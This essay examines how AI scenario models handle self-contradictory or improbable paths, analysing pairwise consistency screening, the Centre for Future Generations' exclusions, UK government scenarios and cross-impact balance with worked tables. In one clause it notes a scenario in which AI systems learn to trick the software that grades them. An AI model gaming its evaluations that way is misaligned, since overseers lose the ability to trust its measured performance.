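# Whether AI forecasting models should keep low-probability scenario paths that contradict themselves

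## What a scenario path is and how it can contradict itself

Scenario models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe possible futures by combining assumptions about a few uncertain factors, such as how fast the technology advances, how many organisations develop it and how governments respond. Some modellers use these futures to forecast, others to test plans. Because the assumptions are combined mechanically, the models produce futures that nobody would have thought to write down, including some that seem to contradict themselves.

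Suppose a modeller assumes that AI progress can be either fast or constrained, and that development can be either centralised, with one or a few organisations in control, or distributed among many. This gives four combinations. Constrained progress with centralised development looks wrong to some modellers, because slow progress gives rivals time to catch up with the leader. They could delete that combination, give it a small probability, or keep it as a test case for policy without assigning it a probability.

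Working modellers face this choice. *The future of AI*, a scenario set from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is based on the same two uncertainties. *AI Futures* (2024), an online book that sets out 64 paths to 2050, is partly based on them too. Its chapter *Convergence Patterns* finds an "internal contradiction" in a path with constrained progress and centralised development, describes the path as a temporary state, and gives it a probability of 2.1%. The book's title page still has placeholders for the author and institution names, so its numbers are not trustworthy as forecasts. But it prints the labels and probabilities of its odd paths side by side, which makes its mistakes easy to trace.

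### Dimensions, states, combinations and paths

A dimension is an uncertain feature of the future that a model varies, such as the pace of progress. A state is a value the dimension can take, such as "constrained". A combination consists of one state for every dimension and describes the world at one time. A scenario path is a sequence of combinations over time or, in a model without time steps, a single combination. Other terms appear in the literature. For example, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, calls dimensions "strategic parameters" and defines scenarios as parameters set to particular values.

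The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, writes it as

v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × … × v_N

where N is the number of dimensions and each v is the number of states in one of them. Six two-way dimensions give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which is the size of the model in *AI Futures*. Nine, the number CFG used, give 2⁹ = 512. Extra states push the total up faster still. Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, which has only five variables, and 15,116,544 in a study of AI risk by Kilian and colleagues, which has fourteen.

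Adding dates multiplies the total further. A model with 64 combinations and three dates has 64³ = 262,144 possible sequences if every move from one combination to the next is allowed. Many modellers avoid this by describing each path with a single combination. *AI Futures* simulates every year from 2025 to 2050 but labels each path with only six letters, one per dimension. That scheme has no label for a world with fast progress until 2032 and constrained progress afterwards.

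Hua and Belfield mostly studied each dimension separately, because 486 combinations were too many to work through by hand. Convergence Analysis objects that this hides how the dimensions affect one another. For example, someone may prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and may also prefer a world where making it safe is easy. It doesn't follow that they should want a late arrival in that world, since an early one might bring the benefits sooner at little risk. Such cases show up only when the dimensions are combined, but generating every combination also produces any that contradict themselves.

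### Four reasons for calling a path inconsistent

Modellers use words such as "inconsistent" and "contradictory" for several different faults. Ritchey works on general morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of a problem's elements and then removes those whose elements do not fit together. He distinguishes three reasons for removing a combination: formal contradictions, empirical incompatibilities and normative constraints. His empirical class includes both impossible and highly improbable combinations. A model that uses probabilities has to separate these two, which makes four reasons in all.

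Two assumptions form a logical or definitional contradiction if they cannot both be true, by logic or by the model's own definitions. In Ritchey's example, from a Swedish policy model of the 1990s, one state placed bomb shelters only in the largest cities and another gave everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. An AI model would have the same fault if it defined "constrained" progress to mean that no AI system can do most office work by 2035, but its employment dimension included a state in which AI systems do most office work by then. Only a change of definition could make those two assumptions compatible, whatever we discover about AI.

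A vague definition can make it impossible to tell whether a path contradicts itself. *AI Futures* describes its low-progress state in one place as the emergence of "fundamental barriers" and in another as a deliberate slowing of AI. Some of its paths combine low progress with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Those paths contradict themselves if the barriers are high enough to keep AI narrow, but not if people have merely slowed the work down, because AGI then arrives late.

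A path can be coherent and still conflict with observed facts. In CFG's "Plateau" story, progress in AI capabilities has levelled off by late 2026. A modeller who uses the story later has to check whether systems kept improving through that year. If they did, the story as dated is ruled out, subject to argument about how to measure improvement, but a plateau could still happen later. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, appliedAI Institute's framework for the next 36 months, last updated in August 2026, still puts the probability of a plateau at 5%.

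In a *causal tension*, the assumptions can all be true together, but known causes make them less likely to stay that way. *All 64 Scenarios Detailed*, an appendix to *AI Futures*, has a path in which every dimension takes its most welcome state: progress is fast, AGI arrives, AI complements workers, the safety problem is solved, many organisations share development and governance stays democratic. The appendix rates this path at 0.98% and attributes the low figure to "internal tensions". The term fits, because the rising cost of computing power favours a few large developers, and a machine that can do most work gives employers a reason to replace staff. The path is still possible, since governments can break up firms and subsidise jobs. Some tense combinations are also transient, meaning they can occur but tend to turn into something else.

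A modeller may strike out a path because they judge that nobody would choose it. For example, a country with a clear lead in AI might halt its own most advanced projects while its main rival carries on. Nothing in logic or physics forbids this, so a modeller who strikes it out is relying on a view of what governments are willing to do. Ritchey's normative constraints are similar, though they concern what the modelling group itself thinks sensible or right. They can be practical, about what works, or ethical, about how people ought to be treated. Both kinds belong in a model built to choose a policy, but they are dangerous in a forecast because people do foolish and wicked things. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) asks modellers to use normative constraints with care and to label them clearly.

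According to Ritchey, formal contradictions are usually a small portion of the constraints in a morphological model, and most of the rest are empirical or normative. He bases this on his experience with client projects, mainly on policy and organisation, and gives no count. If AI forecasting models are similar, most of the paths that modellers call contradictory are logically possible but seem implausible or undesirable to them.

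### Why a contradictory path cannot have a probability of 0.7%

Under the rules of probability, two assumptions that cannot both be true have a joint probability of exactly zero. Yet *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* gives 0.65% to a path it calls a "logical inconsistency" and 0.76% to one it calls a "technical contradiction". It also has a bottom tier of 24 paths, each below 0.5%, that includes "technically impossible states". These states don't belong in a tier for small probabilities, because their probability is zero.

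The appendix's key to its six-letter codes shows that both named cases are mislabeled, and that the combinations their letters describe can reasonably have a positive probability. The appendix explains the path at 0.65%, ABBBAB, as high progress that leads to constrained development. Its letters mean high progress, no AGI, displaced workers, failed safety, distributed development and authoritarian governance. None of these means constrained development, and no two exclude each other. The path at 0.76%, AABBAB, is supposedly contradictory because AGI arrives and AI complements workers, but its third letter means that AI displaces them. *Convergence Patterns* rates the same path at 1.8% and presents it as a resilient democracy, although its last letter means authoritarian governance.

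Even the verbal description of ABBBAB, taken literally, contains no contradiction, because high progress that *leads to* constrained development is a sequence. Development can't be both fast and constrained at the same date, but it can be fast in 2028 and constrained in 2035, for example after a public backlash. *Convergence Patterns* puts the chance of a move from its group of fast-progress paths to its constrained group at 8 to 12%. A modeller who leaves time out of the description can easily mistake a change for a contradiction.

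A common first step in estimating a path's probability is to estimate each dimension separately and multiply. *AI Futures* puts high progress at 91.1%, no AGI at 55.7%, displacement at 74.9%, failed safety at 40.3%, distributed development at 22.1% and authoritarian governance at 63.9%. The product is about 2.2%, which would be the probability of ABBBAB if the six dimensions were independent. The book then adjusts for causal links between them. A product of positive numbers is always positive, so multiplication alone gives all 64 cells some probability, including any that contradict themselves. The modeller has to set a cell to zero by hand if it combines states that exclude each other by definition.

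A more defensible reading of the 0.7% is that it expresses doubt about whether the path is contradictory. A modeller may suspect that two assumptions exclude each other without being certain, perhaps because the definitions are loose or the argument for the clash has a gap. Recording that doubt is legitimate, but the path should then carry the label "possibly contradictory", with the reason for the doubt next to it. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the number reflects considered doubt, a coding error or a leftover from the multiplication.

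### Forecasts and planning sets

Whether an unlikely path deserves a place also depends on what the model is for. A forecasting model that spreads probability over a full list of combinations has to make the probabilities add up to 100%. Giving a true contradiction zero probability makes the rest more accurate, because the contradiction cannot happen. Deleting a path that is tense but still possible moves its probability to the remaining paths, making each look a little more likely than the modeller believes. A forecast should therefore keep a tense path, even a dull or useless one.

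A set of scenarios made for planning doesn't have to cover every possible future. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers five narratives for testing policies, which it describes as "internally coherent, contrasting futures". It says that they are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will include elements of each, and that one could turn into another. The probabilities of such scenarios therefore need not add up to 100%. A path belongs in the set if it tests a plan severely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues for this with an example from defence planning. Armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan even where they think it improbable, because the consequences would be so great. The study recommends the same approach for AI, with attention to scenarios that are plausible,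 consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is lacking.

None of this justifies keeping a path that truly contradicts itself. Sarma and colleagues ask for plausible scenarios and the UK government asks for coherent ones, and planning for a world that cannot exist is wasted effort. Planning and forecasting differ in how they treat paths that are possible but improbable. A planner may keep a path with a 1% probability and drop one with a 15% probability because it would call for no new preparation, but doing so in a forecast would clearly be an error.

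Convergence Analysis gives planners a further reason not to rely on small probabilities: forecasts about AI have a poor record. It cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that the site's predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance, though it notes that another analysis, of different questions, was more favorable. If the numbers are that rough, the difference between 0.5% and 2% is a weak reason to drop a scenario. But planners still need some estimate of likelihood because, as Convergence Analysis concedes, most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

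Contradictory combinations do have one use, which comes before forecasting or planning. In the Swedish shelter model, one dimension came from a study of economic and technical feasibility and another from a government programme. Some options under one were incompatible with options under the other. Ritchey argues that finding such pairs shows planners where different parties' positions conflict, so he objects to colleagues who want to design models without such overlaps from the start. He also values the pairwise check partly because it exposes badly defined concepts. An AI modeller who finds that "constrained" and "centralised" cannot both hold under the definitions in use should record what this shows about the definitions before removing the combination from the model.

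## Removing combinations that do not fit together

The usual way to remove unwanted combinations is to check their states in pairs. This procedure comes from general morphological analysis, developed by the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky. Ritchey, its most active recent advocate, calls the checking stage cross-consistency assessment. Reviewers answer a few hundred short questions instead of reading more combinations than they could ever get through. But a single answer can delete a quarter of the futures in a model, so a careless one can do a lot of damage.

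### How the pairwise check works

Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, explains the method with an example of four friends planning a holiday. The holiday has six dimensions: length, whether it has one destination or several stops, distance, transport, accommodation and cost. Each dimension has three to six states, such as "tent" or "hotel" for accommodation, which combine into 16,200 possible holidays.

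The friends compare each state with every state of the other dimensions and ask whether the two go together. This takes 397 comparisons, so they don't have to read all 16,200 holidays. If they decide that a trip of less than a day does not go with an aeroplane, they mark that pair with a cross, and a computer deletes every holiday that contains it. Business travellers do fly out and back in a day, so a cross means that these friends don't find the pair sensible, not that it is impossible.

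The number of comparisons is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every pair of dimensions, where vᵢ is the number of states in dimension i. For N dimensions with two states each, this is 2N(N − 1), while the number of combinations is 2ᴺ. Nine such dimensions need 144 comparisons but produce 512 combinations, and the gap grows quickly as the modeller adds dimensions.

Before comparing any states, Ritchey asks whether the two dimensions constrain each other directly. If they do so only through a third dimension, the modeller should not rule out any combinations of their states. Suppose that slow AI progress limits job losses only because firms make less use of weaker systems. The modeller should then compare progress with adoption, and adoption with job losses. Also ruling out slow progress with heavy job losses would wrongly delete worlds in which firms adopt existing systems widely and cut staff. In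 the UK government's "Open Frontier" scenario, for example, progress slows but significant adoption still displaces many workers.

Zwicky worked by hand and used only two marks, for possible and impossible pairs. Ritchey uses software to keep track of the pairs, which lets him add a third mark for those that are possible but unlikely or awkward. He also records whether each objection is formal, empirical or normative, and may add a flag such as "wild card" for a pair that new technology could make possible. AI modellers need the third mark for pairs that are in tension but still possible.

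Sometimes one state clashes with every state of another dimension. Crossing out all those pairs would remove the state from the model, so Ritchey's software requires the modeller to add a further state such as "not relevant". He also wants the group to write down its reasons as it works, because clients will ask why it ruled out some pairs and allowed others.

### Why one forbidden pair removes a quarter of the combinations

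In a model with N two-way dimensions, a forbidden pair fixes the states of two dimensions and leaves the other N − 2 free, so it appears in 2ᴺ⁻² combinations, a quarter of the total. In the 64-path model of *AI Futures*, ruling out constrained progress together with centralised development would delete 16 paths. These include democracies and dictatorships, worlds with and without AGI, and worlds where the safety problem is solved and where it is not. All 16 would be deleted, even though some may be much easier to believe than others.

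More generally, forbidding a pair of states removes 1/(vₐ × v_b) of the combinations, where vₐ and v_b are the numbers of states in the two dimensions. If both have four states, it removes a sixteenth. Each judgement therefore removes a larger share when the states are fewer and broader. A modeller who doubts only that a single developer could stay in control through a slowdown could split "centralised" into "one developer" and "a few developers". With two states for progress and three for development, forbidding "one developer" with a slowdown removes a sixth of the combinations and keeps those that pair a slowdown with "a few developers". Ritchey recommends splitting a state whenever it proves too broad to judge.

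Two forbidden pairs that involve four different dimensions leave ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 of the combinations, slightly more than half, because some combinations contain both pairs. If the pairs share a state, more combinations contain both, and 5/8 remain. According to Ritchey, between 1% and 10% of the combinations survive the whole process in most morphological models. He adds that models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to confidently exclude developments that far ahead.

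### How the Centre for Future Generations reached its scenarios

CFG ran its scenario project from August 2024 to April 2025. It reports starting with 25 parameters, its word for dimensions, although its published tables list only 22. It chose parameters for which a change could alter an important decision about AI. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It set aside some of the others, such as public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan, as too far "upstream", meaning that they mainly influence the nine. It set aside the rest, such as job losses, as too far "downstream", meaning that they mainly follow from the nine.

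This choice shrank the model far more than any later check. Twenty-five two-way dimensions would have given 33,554,432 combinations instead of 512.

Each of the nine records whether something has happened by the time in question:

- AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI agents can make the entire process of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it. (This is "automated AI R&D".)
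- Guardrails in closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method of "scalable alignment", which keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when the systems are too capable for people to check.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer, from anywhere, is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
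- Anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers) of a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage from AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

CFG then discarded combinations that it found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", working with pairs and triplets of states. It published four exclusions.

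| States excluded together | Combinations removed by this exclusion alone | CFG's reason |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D, no scalable alignment | 128 | Misalignment is less of a risk when AI is less capable |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no multilateral agreement | 64 | The first two cannot both hold without an agreement |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | 128 | Cases of misuse matter more for policy |
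| Escalating US–China rivalry, no automated AI R&D | 128 | AI would probably not become a security priority |

The four numbers add up to 448, but many combinations fall under more than one exclusion. Splitting the nine dimensions into groups, with each exclusion confined to one group, makes the remaining combinations easier to count. Seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement remain, as do three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry form one group because two exclusions share the state "no automated AI R&D", and five of their eight combinations remain. No exclusion involves the dimension for office agents, so both of its states remain. The total is 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 210, or 41% of the original 512.

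CFG turned the remaining combinations into ten narratives by grouping similar ones and asking which groups policymakers most needed to see. Most of the narrowing therefore relied on judgement, both before and after the published exclusions. CFG revised the narratives after further rounds of expert feedback and published five scenarios with two endings each, without assigning likelihoods to them.

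The exclusions also raised the share of combinations with automated AI R&D, from half of the original 512 to 80% of the remaining 210 (168 combinations). The share rose because two of the four exclusions happen to remove combinations without automated R&D, not because of any evidence that it is likely. Anyone who treated the remaining combinations as a fair sample of the future would therefore expect fast progress without good reason.

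### Do the four exclusions hold up?

The alignment exclusion removes a combination that is possible. CFG argues that without automated research, AI is less likely to become highly capable, so it matters less whether anyone has solved alignment. That is a sound reason to stop asking about alignment in those worlds, but the exclusion as printed deletes the worlds where alignment is unsolved and keeps the ones where it is solved. Every remaining slow-progress world therefore has a working method for controlling AI that is too advanced for people to check, which seems less likely than having no such method. When CFG closed its study in April 2025, developers had achieved neither scalable alignment nor automated R&D, so the exclusion deletes the combination that described the world then. It also seems to delete CFG's own "Plateau" story, in which AI systems learn to trick the software that grades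 them.

Ritchey's "not relevant" state would fix this. The modeller would merge the solved and unsolved versions of each slow-progress world into one and leave alignment unspecified. The total would still be 210, because merging two combinations reduces the count by one, just as deleting one does.

CFG gives two conflicting definitions of the narrow US lead used in the front-runner exclusion. Its table of parameters defines it as a lead of less than one year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes it as a lead of at least one year. Under the second definition, the exclusion would remove an ordinary case, because an American company that leads everyone by a year also puts the US a year ahead of China. CFG must therefore have meant the definition in the table.

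Even so, the two states exclude each other only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, both states would hold, because the leading American developer would be behind its Chinese rival and therefore less than a year ahead of it. The same could happen with a front-runner from a third country. CFG supports the exclusion by noting that companies currently lead AI development, but this does not show where those companies are. The UK government warns, in its outlook to 2040 for a world of slow progress, that China could pull ahead of the US. Dropping this exclusion would restore 30 combinations and bring the total to 240. A better model would replace the two dimensions with a single one for who leads, with states such as "American front-runner", "Chinese front-runner", "other front-runner" and "no front-runner".

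CFG says it made the open-weight exclusion to focus on worlds where people misuse powerful open models. It left out worlds where such models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the number of scenarios manageable. However, the printed coding deletes worlds with powerful open models and *inadequate* guardrails, where misuse is to be expected. To match CFG's explanation, it should delete those with adequate guardrails. The error is easy to miss because either version removes 128 combinations and leaves 210 overall. The definition of the guardrails dimension also doesn't fit the exclusion, because it covers closed models and biological design tools but not open-weight models.

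CFG excludes an arms race without automated research on causal grounds, writing that AI would "likely not" become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. That wording makes the combination improbable rather than impossible. Governments can also race towards something they only expect, as long as each fears that the other will get there first.

Rivalry can even slow progress. In the UK government's Open Frontier scenario, progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits computing power. CFG notes a similar mechanism in its list of upstream factors: a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry would both hinder the growth of computing power and make a US–China arms race more likely. A single event would thus push the world towards the combination that the exclusion rules out. CFG had already set the Taiwan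 factor aside, so the model no longer contained the most obvious route to that combination.

Events could disprove this exclusion, because both dimensions have thresholds. The political condition is that each government has launched a project to outpace the other, through investments of more than $10 billion, nationalisation or a far-reaching public-private partnership. The technical condition is that AI still cannot speed up the whole research process threefold. If both conditions held on the same date, the combination would be possible.

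In June 2026 the UK government reported that US policy had moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach aimed at global leadership, and that Chinese developers had ended America's uncontested lead. This counts against CFG's reasoning, because the US government had made AI leadership a national goal without waiting for proof of runaway research gains. It doesn't show that the US or Chinese government had crossed the threshold. A $10 billion subsidy for chips or data centres would qualify only if its purpose was to beat the other country to a decisive advantage, and governments seldom state that purpose in writing. The technical threshold is also hard to observe, since it includes abilities that developers have but do not use and covers the entire research process, so faster coding alone would not meet it.

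The exclusions also leave some strange pairs in place. Of the 210 remaining combinations, 84 have AI agents that can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine office tasks. In 48, the US and China are in an escalating race while both belong to a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI. Both pairs are possible, since research agents might be highly specialised and a treaty might follow a race that had already begun. But they are about as odd as the arms-race pair that CFG removed, so a reader would want to know why CFG kept them.

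### A survey in place of pairwise judgements

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to a much larger model. Its fourteen dimensions include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, how widely the technology spreads and which kind of actor develops it. They report 47 states, but their results list 46, which also matches their total number of combinations. A full pairwise check of 46 states would take 981 comparisons.

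Morphological studies normally rely on a small group that debates each pair of states. Kilian and colleagues thought this unsuitable for AI, where experts disagree widely, and ran a survey instead. They received 79 responses on how likely the states were and 42 on how great their impact would be. Respondents rated each state on its own, and the model averaged the two ratings for every pair.

Averaging the likelihoods of two states does not show whether the states fit together. Respondents gave a slow transition a likelihood of 0.33, a fast one 0.45 and centralised development 0.38. Slow and centralised therefore score 0.355 as a pair, while fast and centralised score 0.415. The gap comes entirely from the ratings for speed, and would be the same whether slow progress made centralised development impossible or certain. Kilian and colleagues regard centralised development as comparable to a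 fast transition, because both involve a small group pulling ahead in secret, but this view does not affect the scores.

The ratings also aren't probabilities. The three possible arrival times for advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years) exclude one another, so their probabilities could total at most 1, but their likelihood ratings of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43 add up to 1.51.

Kilian and colleagues include a consistency assessment, which removes logically inconsistent pairs. Their example is a state paired with itself, which occurs because the matrix lists every state along both axes. A clustering program then groups the remaining pairs by how similar their scores are, and these groups form the basis for the scenarios. The method draws on a wide range of opinion and avoids the biases of a single committee, but it can also put two states that are in tension into a scenario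 without anyone having checked whether they fit together.

### The UK government's five scenarios

In 2023, the UK government used workshops and morphological analysis to develop its first set of AI scenarios, with more than 70 experts taking part. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

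Thirteen of the 32 combinations survive, or 41%, the same share that survives CFG's published exclusions. This is well above Ritchey's usual 1–10%, as expected for models of an uncertain future with only two states per dimension. In both projects, most of the final narrowing came from choosing which futures were worth describing.

For the June 2026 edition, the UK government separated labour displacement from adoption, so that the level of AI use in a scenario would not imply what happens to jobs. In the new "Augmented Growth" scenario, adoption is strong, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. Splitting a dimension can thus let a model include a future that a cruder one would have excluded.

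Each of the six uncertainties now has a scale from 1 to 5, which would allow 15,625 combinations. The ends of the scales are less extreme than they look. For example, a score of 1 for capability still means that AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. A modeller who reused the scenarios and read that score as a halt in progress would see contradictions where there are none.

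The UK government also states one of its exclusions. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but it acknowledges that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is restricted or if there are legal, cultural or organisational barriers. A department that needs this case can therefore add it.

The five scenarios also omit slow progress with highly concentrated development. On the scale for distribution, where 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, the two slow-progress scenarios score 3 and 5. Yet the UK government expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. If it did and progress slowed, none of the five would describe the result.

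The UK government allows one of its five scenarios to turn into another, so a missing combination matters less than it would in a fixed list. In the outlook for "Slow Burn", for example, the slowdown could end in a sudden breakthrough that catches institutions by surprise. A combination missing from the five might still occur for a few years while one scenario changes into another. In a model that doesn't allow such changes, deleting a combination also removes it as a temporary stage.

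### What the check gains and what it misses

The case for screening is mostly practical. CFG needed eight months and advice from 20 outside experts to produce ten endings, and nobody could write 512 stories with the same care or read them all. A pairwise question is also narrow enough for a specialist to answer. Someone who knows the chip industry can say whether a blockade of Taiwan is compatible with rapid growth in computing power without having a view on the whole future of AI.

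Publishing exclusions also lets outsiders check them. Anyone can find the error in CFG's open-weight coding because CFG printed the coding rather than just presenting ten scenarios as the most plausible.

The main technical weakness of the pairwise method is that it can miss combinations that are inconsistent only when three or more states occur together. Kempf's example is a week in an all-inclusive hotel for less than €500. The friends could spend a week in a tent for that price, a weekend in the hotel for that price, or a week in the hotel for more, so no pair of states is inconsistent even though the three together are. Kempf notes that the method assumes most inconsistent combinations contain at least one inconsistent pair.

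Checking every triplet is rarely worthwhile. CFG's nine dimensions contain 84 groups of three, each with eight possible sets of states, so checking them all would take 672 judgements. Reading all 512 full combinations would be quicker. CFG was right to check only selected triplets, such as the one in its front-runner exclusion, though this relies on somebody suspecting the problem in advance.

Screening also hides the judgements behind it, because the remaining scenarios don't show why others were deleted. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) used morphological analysis to build ten scenarios for the next thousand years. It first describes inconsistent scenarios as those that are "logically impossible or paradoxical", but a few lines later includes those with "unlikely qualities". Deleting both kinds may do little harm in that paper, which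 aimed to imagine what kinds of technology astronomers might detect on other planets. In a forecast, it would give zero probability to scenarios that are only unlikely.

CFG's study deleted one group of worlds because a question seemed less pressing, another because it assumed an American front-runner, a third for relevance and a fourth as improbable. None of the four exclusions removes a true contradiction. Apart from the slips in coding and definition, they are defensible in a set of stories for policymakers. But a forecaster using the same nine dimensions would have to restore all 302 deleted combinations and give each a probability, however small.

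## Testing whether a combination would last

Pairwise screening either accepts or rejects the combination of constrained progress and centralised development. But modellers who call this combination temporary and those who call it lasting agree that it can occur, and disagree about what happens next. They can study that question with cross-impact balance, a method in which they score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of other dimensions, then look for combinations in which every state is supported by the rest.

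### How cross-impact balance works

A researcher at the University of Stuttgart introduced the method in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains the steps and proves the main mathematical results.

Experts first judge whether a state in one dimension directly promotes or hinders a state in another. They give their answer as an impact score, usually a whole number from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each score covers only one direction, so the experts score the effect of slow progress on centralisation separately from the effect of centralisation on progress.

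The modeller then picks a combination and, for each state in the model, adds up the scores it receives from the states in that combination. The total is the state's impact sum. A combination is consistent if, in every dimension, no other state has a higher impact sum than the one it contains:

Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l), for every dimension j and every state l of that dimension

Here zᵢ is the combination's state in dimension i, and C(a, b) is the score for the effect of state a on state b. Ties count as consistent. "Consistent" has a stronger meaning here than in pairwise screening because the combination must also be self-sustaining.

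Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five people who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion even though neither listens to the other, because the method accounts for indirect influences through the rest of the group.

Adding up scores can also catch some three-way clashes that a pairwise check misses. In Kempf's holiday example, a week in an all-inclusive hotel for under €500 was impossible, though each pair of states was possible. Suppose "under €500" receives −1 from a week, +2 from a weekend, −1 from the hotel and +2 from a tent, and the more expensive state receives the opposite scores. "Under €500" then totals +1 for a week in a tent or a weekend in the hotel, but −2 for a week in the hotel, where the more expensive state totals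 +2.

### Constrained progress with centralised development

A small model shows how the method treats the disputed pair. It adds a third dimension to pace and development, barriers to entry, which are either high or low. Barriers are whatever makes it hard for a new developer to compete at the frontier. The scores are invented, based on the assumptions that fast progress helps a leader stay ahead, that high barriers and centralised development reinforce each other, and that both slow progress by weakening competition.

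| Effect of | on fast | on centralised | on high barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | +1 | +1 |
| Constrained | – | −1 | −1 |
| Centralised | −1 | – | +2 |
| Distributed | +1 | – | −2 |
| High barriers | −2 | +2 | – |
| Low barriers | +2 | −2 | – |

Each dimension has two states, and an impact score on one is the negative of the score on the other. For example, high barriers score +2 on centralised development and −2 on distributed development. Whenever a state's impact sum is negative, the other state therefore has more support.

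The next table gives the impact sums of the states in all eight combinations.

| Combination | Pace | Development | Barriers | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, centralised, high | −3 | +3 | +3 | No |
| Fast, centralised, low | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Fast, distributed, high | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Fast, distributed, low | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Constrained, centralised, high | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
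| Constrained, centralised, low | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Constrained, distributed, high | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Constrained, distributed, low | −3 | +3 | +3 | No |

Constrained progress with centralised development is consistent when barriers are high. Slow progress works against centralisation with a score of −1, but high barriers outweigh this with +2. When barriers are low, both influences work against centralisation, and the sum falls to −3. A modeller who forbids the pair regardless of barriers therefore deletes a combination that can support itself, while one who always accepts it as lasting keeps a combination that would soon break down when barriers are low.

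The disagreement then narrows to two conditions, which are easier to investigate. For high barriers and slow progress to last together, the barriers must protect a leader more than slow progress exposes it to rivals. The leader must also be able to keep the barriers high, even though slow progress tends to lower them. Both conditions hold here only because of the invented scores.

The other consistent combination (fast, distributed and low) is the exact opposite of the first. It is consistent because the scores are symmetric. Weimer-Jehle proves that if every score stays the same when both states are swapped for their opposites, the opposite of a consistent combination is also consistent. A modeller who scores symmetrically for convenience may therefore get a second stable future without evidence for it. In this example, symmetric scores imply that constrained progress weakens a leader exactly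 as much as fast progress strengthens one, which need not be true.

### Where unstable combinations lead

If a combination is inconsistent, the modeller can change the states that lack support and see what follows. Changing one state alters the sums of the others, so this may take several steps. It ends at a fixed point, which is a consistent combination, or in a cycle, where the same inconsistent combinations recur. The weight of a fixed point or cycle is the number of starting combinations that lead to it, including its own members.

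Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for making the changes:

- Change every badly supported state at once to the one with the highest sum.
- Change them all at once, but move each only to a neighbouring state, for example from "low" to "medium" rather than to "high".
- Change only the dimension with the largest gap between the sum of its present state and the highest sum.
- Rank the dimensions by how quickly they react in reality, and change only the fastest one that lacks support.

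All four rules lead to the same set of consistent combinations, but the cycles and weights can differ. When each dimension has only two states, the first two rules are identical.

One example combines constrained progress, centralised development and low barriers. All three states lack support, and the gap is largest for development, so the third rule changes development to distributed first. Low barriers and distributed development then both favour fast progress, so the combination becomes fast progress, distributed development and low barriers, and stays there. This agrees with modellers who call the pair a passing state.

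Updating all three dimensions at once turns the same combination into its opposite, with fast AI progress, development distributed across many developers, and high barriers to entry. None of those states has support either, so the next update reverses all three, and the two combinations alternate for ever. It is implausible that all three would reverse together at every step in the real world. The cycle arises because each dimension's update uses the old states of the others and ignores how they are changing in the same step.

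The weights also depend on how the dimensions change. If the worst-fitting dimension changes first, four of the eight starting combinations lead to each fixed point. If all the dimensions change at once, two lead to each fixed point and the other four lead to the cycle. These numbers are not probabilities, because each starting combination is counted equally, including those far from the current state of the world.

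Under the fourth rule, the outcome of the example depends on how quickly each factor reacts. If barriers react fastest, they rise from low to high before rivals catch up, and the leader ends up in the stable constrained, centralised combination. If development reacts fastest, rivals catch up first, and the world moves to fast progress, distributed development and low barriers. If pace reacts fastest, progress speeds up first, and the outcome depends on which of the other two factors reacts next. The scores are the same in every case, so we cannot use them to determine whether barriers would rise before rivals catch up.

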